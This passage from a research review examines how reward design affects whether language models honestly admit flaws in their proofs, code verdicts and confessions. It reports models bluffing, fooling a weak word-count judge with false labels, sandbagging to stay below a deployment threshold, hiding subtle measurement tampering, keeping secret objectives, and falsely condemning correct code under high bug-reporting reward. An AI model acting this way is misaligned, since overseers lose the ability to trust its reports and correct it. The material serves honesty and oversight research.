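The pull fades as the model settles on the right verdict for correct functions, because W_o then approaches zero. A model between the two thresholds should therefore call fewer buggy functions buggy at first, then recover. At pr/b = 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the Qwen coding model called buggy fell from 66% to 0%, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi fell from 65% to 7% and reached 49% after 200 steps. The Datalog model started at 99% and fell only to 84–94% at the same ratio or slightly lower ones.

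Bottman and Oblomkov also trained the coding model at 1.25 on buggy functions alone, which removes the pull. After ten steps it called 92% of buggy functions buggy, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. After 30 steps it also called every correct function buggy, because nothing in training discouraged this.

### Paying too much for honesty

A higher reward for BUGGY can spill over in the other direction and make the model condemn correct functions. These are the two code models' final verdicts:

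| pr/b | Qwen: buggy functions called buggy | Qwen: correct functions called correct | Phi: buggy functions called buggy | Phi: correct functions called correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models called about half of the correct functions buggy, although this never earned a reward because a correct function has no valid counterexample. A similar reward for proofs could thus teach a model to find fault with sound proofs, even if the meta-verifier rejected every invented flaw. Based on the measured spillover, this harm was predicted to begin at a ratio of about 2.15–2.2. The results at 2 and 3 fit that prediction, but the exact point is untested.

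Balanced accuracy, the average of the two percentages for each model, changed much less. It was highest at a ratio of 2, where it rose from 73% to 76.5% for the Qwen model and from 69.5% to 72% for Phi. At a ratio of 3, it was 69% for Qwen and 69.5% for Phi. These are single runs on 337 functions of each kind, so the gains may be partly noise. The reward changed which verdict the models preferred much more than it changed how well they told the two kinds of function apart.

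### Starting generously

The race and the dip both do their damage early, so Bottman and Oblomkov tried starting with a high reward and lowering it later. While the reward is high, the model gets better at producing evidence and settles its verdicts on the other kind of problem. Lowering the reward should then be safe if the ratio is still above 1 at the model's new p.

They trained the two-level Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised p from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut the reward to a level that would have given a ratio of 0.95 at the original p but gave 1.06 at the improved p. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps, whereas honesty had dipped to between 6% and 48% in the runs that started at the lower reward. Bluffs reappeared after the cut, reaching about 8% of the answers to underivable problems, but they received less reward than honest attempts and declined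 again.

On the three-level problems, sharpening served as the generous phase and was followed by training with a reward worth 0.92 at the original p. All three runs stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78–82%. The three runs that had this reward from the start fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%.

Cutting the reward may be safe somewhat earlier than this rule allows. In another run, they gave random rewards in the generous phase, so p didn't improve. The ratio was only 0.93 when they cut the reward and switched to the real checker. Honesty then fell from nearly 100% to 29% before recovering to 83%, by which time p had risen to 0.85. A developer who wants to avoid this drop has good reason to use the real checker from the start.

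### Can a bluffing model still tell?

Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe to test whether the collapsed Datalog models had lost the ability to recognise underivable problems. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of a model's internal activations with a cutoff. They fitted the probe to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, using the activations at the end of each problem, when the model had not yet written any of its answer. The probe classified 99% of held-out problems correctly.

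They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten collapsed models that had started from the two-level model. These models now called almost every problem derivable, but their activations still clearly separated derivable problems from underivable ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.92–0.99, so it scored a randomly chosen derivable problem higher than a randomly chosen underivable one at least 92% of the time.

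Using the same fixed probe gives better evidence than fitting a new one, which could learn the distinction from its own training examples. The problems also came in matched pairs with the same facts, number of rules and length, so the probe couldn't rely on those clues. The result is strong evidence that losing the relevant information was not what caused the models to collapse.

The probe result is weaker evidence that the models knew the truth and hid it. After training, the probe's scores for underivable problems had moved towards those for derivable ones, and at its original cutoff it classified 55–98% of the underivable problems as derivable. The original model almost always gave the right verdict, so a probe fitted to it could have picked up the verdict the model was about to give instead of the truth. If so, training changed that verdict but left a trace of the old distinction between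 the two kinds of problem.

A probe may also read information that the model doesn't use in its answers. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how to check this by removing the probe's direction from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Bottman and Oblomkov did not run this check. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four requirements for treating an internal representation as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The probe result supports accuracy on one narrow task, but doesn't establish that the representation is consistent across related statements, works the same way on other subjects, or guides what the model does.

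Even if the probe had failed, the models could still have kept the distinction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a representation can contain information that a linear probe can't detect.

### How far this carries over to proofs

DeepSeek's generator faces a similar choice when its proof has a fatal flaw. A false claim earns 1 − d of the self-analysis reward on average and an admission earns m · d, where d is again the verifier's chance of catching the flaw and m the average meta-verifier score for admissions. Putting these in place of b and pr gives

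pr / b = m · d / (1 − d)

With m = 0.8, the ratio is above 1 when the verifier catches more than about 56% of such flaws, the same condition as before. At the catch rates from the benchmark of 888 proofs, the ratio would be about 0.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the verifier, 1.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 2.2 with GPT-5.5.

Correct proofs would also push the generator towards claiming success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 78% of the correct proofs, so truthfully scoring a correct proof 1 would earn about 0.78 more than inventing a flaw that the meta-verifier rejects. On a flawed proof, admitting the flaw would earn only about 0.27 more than falsely claiming success. If s is close to 1, as in the small models, honesty would rise from the start only if the generator were undecided on about three flawed proofs for every correct one. Otherwise, the generator would overclaim more at first, even with a verifier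 well above the 56% condition.

A verifier can also be good enough to improve a model's proofs but too weak to keep the model's verdicts on them honest. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that when a verifier's errors are random, GRPO moves a model towards correct answers as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. They confirmed this boundary by adding errors to the rewards of a model learning to program. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of correct proofs and 62% of flawed ones, so it would easily meet this condition. But at a ratio of 0.5, the self-analysis reward would favour false claims on flawed proofs, and a developer who tracked only proof quality could miss this.

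The analogy is weakest in assuming that a bluff is always rewarded. The experiments rewarded bluffing on every buggy function by design, whereas a proof verifier misses only some flaws, so the ratio can differ between kinds of flaw. With m = 0.8, it is about 15 for flaws that the verifier catches 95% of the time and 0.2 for those it catches 20% of the time, which is why a selective generator does best by admitting only the first kind. But if the generator's verdicts on both kinds move together, as the small models' verdicts did early in training, honesty about the first kind would partly protect honesty about the second.

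On research-level proofs, a verifier may miss so many errors that the experiments apply quite well. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares four checking systems on 21 proofs. Three repeatedly accepted proofs with embedded errors. The fourth, which checked each step strictly, found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones.

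The verifier can also get worse relative to the generator during training. In a study described in *Checking the Checkers*, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. With m = 0.8, that would lower the ratio from 1.7 to 0.16. In the Datalog experiments, practice improved the odds for honesty because the checker was exact. With a proof verifier, practice could also make bluffs more convincing, and this effect may be the more important one on hard problems. DeepSeek's repeated retraining of the verifier should help.

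The code and Datalog models stated their verdict first and then supported it, while DeepSeek's generator examines its proof before giving a score, so its verdict may depend more on what it finds. The generator also judges its own proof and can repair a flaw instead of admitting or hiding it. Bottman and Oblomkov tested only models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps, and did not test open-ended tasks.

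The exact threshold would also change if DeepSeek divided advantages by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this would lower the threshold for their main Datalog model from 1 to about 0.77, but they did not train a model this way to check. The division would give much more weight to groups in which every honest attempt succeeds, because their rewards differ only by the small gap between r and b.

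## Does it help to reward honesty separately from the task?

Rewarding honesty separately probably helps when the model knows that it has failed and a judge can easily check the admission. OpenAI tested such a reward on a large model, which learned to admit failures that the grader of its answers had missed. It is less clear whether the reward made the model more honest or only more thorough. Nobody appears to have tried this on a proof-writing model.

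### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that Joglekar and colleagues tested on GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models. After answering a user, the model must then write a confession, a report that lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, analyses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.

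A separate judge model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness, and this score affects only how the model is trained to confess. So if a model cheats on a task and admits it, it keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets a further reward for the admission. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI trained confessions 25% of the time, on different examples from those it used to train the task.

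DeepSeek's method has a similar safeguard, since admitting an error in the self-analysis can't lower the proof's score. But DeepSeek adds the two rewards together, so the proof and the self-analysis get the same advantage. A failed proof therefore lowers the advantage for an accurate admission, and an accurate self-analysis raises the advantage for the proof.

Separate rewards would produce quite different updates. The table uses the earlier group of four responses, all with ms = 1. In the last two columns, the verifier's score alone determines the proof's advantage, and R_Z alone determines the self-analysis's advantage.

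| Response | s | s′ | Combined advantage | Proof's own advantage | Self-analysis's own advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 1 | +1.41 | +1.51 | +0.58 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.41 | +0.30 | +0.58 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | −1.22 | −0.90 | −1.73 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.90 | +0.58 |

Training with the combined reward suppresses the accurate admission in the fourth response, while training with separate rewards reinforces the admission and still suppresses the failed proof.

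Some evidence suggests that shared blame matters in practice. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They first taught a model to report its failures, then used GRPO to reward only correct solutions. In all 517 relevant groups, the reward signal worked against admissions. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the report from this signal raised the share of failures that the model admitted by 19 percentage points on average. But removing the blame for failures entirely lowered performance on the puzzles, and Feng and colleagues don't think that shared blame explains how often their models admit failure in general.

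### What OpenAI found

OpenAI evaluated the trained model on tasks that tend to provoke cheating, invented facts, broken instructions and scheming. On average, the model failed to comply and then didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all responses, not of failures. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of its responses, it would have left 22% of its failures unconfessed. OpenAI attributes almost all the missing confessions to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions would likewise do little to reveal a gap that a proof generator has overlooked.

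*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed the confessions little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model more often said plainly that it had failed an objective, while the untrained model was more often unsure.

Confessions got worse on one test, which concerned sandbagging (performing badly on purpose). The model had learned that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the missed cases, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't admit that it did so to stay below the limit. A proof generator could similarly admit that a lemma lacks a proof without saying that it tried to prove the lemma and failed.

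The experiment most relevant to proofs used an error-prone judge. OpenAI asked the model to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as alternating between 12 and 18. A weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", even when the true count was different. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failures, but the share of failures that the model confessed rose to nearly 100%.

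A weak judge therefore doesn't always teach a model to hide its failures. But a gap in a proof may not be as easy to check as a word count, even after somebody has pointed out the sentence.

### Why an admission can be easier than a lie

Barak and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that a model that cheated on purpose can easily describe what it did, and the judge has to check only that description, not the whole answer. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem but a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating earns more reward for the answer. Denying the cheat in the confession may also work half the time, but admitting it earns more if the judge can confirm the admission more than half the time.

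The same argument gives a threshold that is directly comparable with DeepSeek's. Suppose that the judge catches an unconfessed flaw with probability d, and that admitting the flaw earns m on average. A confession that leaves out the flaw earns 1 if the judge misses it and 0 otherwise, or 1 − d on average. Admitting the flaw therefore pays more when

d > 1 − m

For a fatal flaw in a proof, DeepSeek's reward requires d > 1 / (1 + m), where m is the average meta-verifier score for an admission. The difference is large:

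| m | DeepSeek: the verifier has to catch more than | Confession: the judge has to catch more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |

The thresholds differ because OpenAI's judge reads the confession before scoring it, so the model can point out a flaw the judge would have missed. Under DeepSeek's reward, pointing out such a flaw earns nothing extra.

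With m = 0.8, even Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected only 38% of the flawed proofs in the earlier benchmark, would be a good enough judge to make admitting a flaw more rewarding than hiding it. DeepSeek could get this benefit without separating its rewards, by giving a reward for every confirmed flaw.

### Did the training make the model more honest?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubted that rewarding honesty separately helps. OpenAI had trained a model to confess on ordinary tasks, which gave it no particular reason to lie about its work, and the model already confessed fairly well before this training. OpenAI analyzed the trained model's mistaken confessions and found no deliberate omissions. When Marks asked for the same analysis of the model before confession training, OpenAI found none there either, which suggests that the training had none to remove.

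Marks first suspected that the model had merely learned the preferences of its training judge. Gabriel Wu of OpenAI replied that the evaluations used a different judge, which checked for one specific misbehaviour in each test, and tasks unlike those in training. Marks accepted this and came to think that training had made the confessions more thorough.

Wu agreed that this might be true but did not rule out a gain in honesty as well. Wu also mentioned that the measurement might be flawed, because the training judge tended to rate longer confessions higher, and these contain more sentences that could pass for an admission. On some tests, the trained model confessed slightly more often to things it hadn't done.

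The word-count experiment is harder to dismiss, because the model had learned to fool the grader and an honest confession would have to admit it. But OpenAI did not repeat the experiment without the confession reward. Wu expected confessions to be much less accurate without it. Marks did not expect them to get worse and thought they might even improve, based on unpublished experiments with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks.

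Greater thoroughness would still help a proof generator, since Shao and colleagues originally complained that the generator didn't examine its own proofs rigorously. Wu argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the right answer is close to being more honest. The two differ when a model has found a gap in its proof and would gain by hiding it, so a test of honesty has to include such cases.

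### Flaws that the judge would miss

In an online discussion of confessions, one commenter described a case where a model might get more reward by hiding a serious failure. Suppose the model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has only a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands and marks the confession as inaccurate. Admitting the tampering then earns 0.95 on average, while omitting it earns 0.999, so the model does best by confessing to some small faults and leaving out the serious one. Others pointed out that this is the problem from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where training can favour a reporter that outputs what its judge will believe.

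Boaz Barak of OpenAI answered that models can't predict their judges perfectly. A model that isn't sure what it can get away with is safer admitting the fault, since it can supply the evidence. This is convincing for crude cheating, but it doesn't resolve the example, which already allows for some uncertainty. The model there puts the chance of discovery at 0.1%, and honesty would earn more reward only if it put that chance above 5%.

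Barak also said that OpenAI was exploring judges with more computation than the model, and heavy penalties for omitting any tampering from a confession. The commenter had suggested a bonus that depends on how serious the confessed fault is. In the example, any one of these changes would make honesty pay if it were large enough:

- **More computation for the judge** would have to raise its chance of noticing the tampering from 0.1% to more than 5%.
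- **A penalty** for a discovered omission would have to be more than 49 times the reward for a perfect confession.
- **A bonus** for admitting the tampering would have to be more than about 5% of the normal reward. If the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about four times the normal reward.

The bonus seems to have the least downside when the judge can follow the explanation, but it also gives the model a reason to exaggerate its faults. Similarly, a high reward for reporting bugs made the small code models report bugs in correct functions.

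Another commenter proposed training on tasks where the developer knows in advance how the model could cheat, so that the judge can recognise even a subtle confession. For proofs, experts or Lean could supply this knowledge by finding flaws in the generator's own proofs that the verifier had missed. But the model's honesty might not carry over to flaws that nobody had found, especially if the model could recognise which tasks the developer had prepared.

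### Other ways to train self-reports

Honesty learned on simple questions can carry over to much harder situations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a factual question, falsely in half of them, and then said honestly whether its answer was true. Li and colleagues then gave the model objectives and told it to keep them secret. One was to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more.

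When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted having one. When the fine-tuned model had no secret objective, it wrongly claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. It still pursued its secret objectives about as successfully as before the training.

In one variation of this experiment, Li and colleagues included the false answers in the conversations but did not train the model to produce them. The model's honesty about secret objectives then largely disappeared. Training on admissions therefore seems to work best when the model admits the kinds of errors it makes itself, as a generator does when it judges its own proofs.

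The other variation used hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training one copy to make admissions that matched the truth mostly removed the wider gain in honesty. Training another copy to make admissions that matched what the model believed restored much of that gain.

This is a problem for any reward that depends on an outside standard. When DeepSeek's verifier is wrong, the reward trains the generator to give a verdict it may not believe, which could weaken its honesty in other situations. Even a perfect answer key could have this effect when the model is confident in a wrong answer. But the experiment trained by imitation on short factual questions, so the effect on proof training is uncertain.

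When instructions from developers and users conflicted, the fine-tuned model also followed the developers less often, in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Since the model had been instructed to keep the secret, some of its apparent honesty may have been disobedience. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model on similar self-reports. Its average honesty rose from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike the training, three of which involved models trained to lie. They also tried to create a separate section of the response in which the model would always be honest. None of their methods worked better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the section. This is evidence against the idea that a separate channel helps in itself, although Barak thought OpenAI's results gave some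 reason for optimism.

Tests on models trained to lie need to be interpreted carefully, because a model trained to state a falsehood may have come to believe it, and then repeating it isn't a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving find that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

OpenAI separates the rewards but trains a single network on both tasks, so learning to confess could still change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter is switched on only after the main model has answered, so the reporter can review the answer but can't influence it.

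They tested it on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its grader and to deny doing so. One bias, for example, favoured mentioning the population of a country even where it was irrelevant. These were the results on an equal mix of responses that did and didn't exploit a bias:

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses flagged | Other responses cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
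| The trained model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The trained model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama model had no information about the invented biases, so the gap between 46.1% and 96.6% suggests that the adapter drew on information in the trained model. In many cases the adapter described the exact bias the response had exploited. The linear probe in *Honesty Is a Race* also found a distinction that no longer appeared in the models' output, but it could only classify the problems, while the adapter also produces an explanation.

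The adapter was very bad at detecting invented statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a statistic without representing it as false. Similarly, a proof generator could credit a false lemma to the literature without representing the claim as false, and it would then have no known falsehood to report.

### Separate rewards for proofs

A developer could use the verifier's score to train only the proof, and the accuracy of the self-verdict to train only the self-analysis. This would remove the incentive that DeepSeek's combined reward sometimes creates to write a deliberately broken proof, because that proof would get a reward of 0 however good the self-analysis was.

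The model could still raise the verifier's score by disguising a gap in the proof. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Readers would at least learn about the gap from an honest self-analysis, as long as the developer didn't use it to lower the proof's reward. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour could make them less effective, since a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by hiding what it did.

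Separate rewards would also weaken an incentive that DeepSeek wanted, which is to find and repair flaws before submitting a proof. Suppose that the model thinks its draft is equally likely to be perfect or fatally flawed. A careful check will reveal any flaw, and the model can repair one flaw in five. If ms is 1, checking before it submits adds the following to its expected reward:

- from a better proof: 0.76 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.076
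- from a more accurate self-verdict: 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12

Checking the proof adds 0.196 to DeepSeek's combined reward. With separate rewards, the proof and the work leading up to it would receive only 0.076 for the check, though GRPO's scaling would change the exact amounts. The model could still get the accuracy reward by checking in its self-analysis, but by then it would be too late to repair the proof. The lost reward matters most on hard problems, where repairs seldom succeed and most of the reward for checking comes from the verdict.

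A developer might recover some of this incentive by having the model revise its proof after the self-analysis and rewarding it for the revised proof's score. DeepSeekMath-V2 revises its proofs this way on hard problems, but only after training.

Another option is to divide credit more finely. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a method that replays a response with and without the information that one reward depends on. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get most of that reward's advantage. In a database query, for example, the tokens that name a wrong column get most of the penalty for a wrong result. Applied to proofs, the method might give the reward for an accurate self-verdict to the checks that led to it, even those the model made while drafting.

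No published experiment appears to compare combined and separate rewards on proofs. The nearest comparison uses problems with checkable answers. FABSVer gives one reward for a solution and its self-verdict, while RISE rewards them in separate responses. Pan and colleagues argue that the combined reward gives a stronger learning signal, because a wrong verdict halves the reward for a correct solution. FABSVer's published results are better on average, but it also has an extra feature. Its training penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and it periodically replaces that copy with the current model. Without these replacements, the results are mixed:

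| Model size | Solved, combined | Solved, separate | Self-verdicts right, combined | Self-verdicts right, separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 25.6% | 24.4% | 78.1% | 74.5% |
| 3 billion | 33.3% | 33.5% | 70.8% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 42.6% | 42.9% | 71.1% | 69.2% |

The two methods also use different learning algorithms, prompts and verdict scales, so comparing these figures doesn't show which kind of reward works better. *SVR* (2026) describes another combined design, for problems with checkable answers. It averages the rewards for solving, self-checking and format over several attempts, then applies that average to every token of the last attempt.

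A fair comparison on proofs would need many training runs of each design. Feng and colleagues repeated the same training 20 times, changing only the random choices. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even splitting the batches differently, which changes only how the computer rounds numbers, made that share vary between 19% and 85%.

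The standard deviation across the 20 runs was 18.5 percentage points. If proof training varied as much, researchers would need about 27 runs of each design for a true difference of 10 points to equal two standard errors. They might need fewer, because Feng and colleagues did not reward admissions, and behaviour varies less when training specifies it clearly. When they trained a model to open with "Thanks for the question" but gave no rule for when to do so, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. With a marker in the prompt that determined when to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly to the end. Admissions also varied less in small tests on some other model families.

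Feng and colleagues found a way to protect honest reports without rewarding them. They penalised the model for drifting from its starting version, but only on failed responses in the right format. Over 19 pairs of runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average share of failures that the model admitted rose from 52% to 84%, and false claims of success fell from 27% to 14%. In the main experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty made the runs more alike but hardly changed the average, and it made the model somewhat worse at the puzzles.

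Such a penalty can only preserve honesty the starting model already has. A direct reward can increase honesty, but their experiments with code confirmed that the reward can't reinforce admissions the model has stopped making. Developers who want to reward a proof generator's honesty should therefore start while the generator still admits some of its failures.
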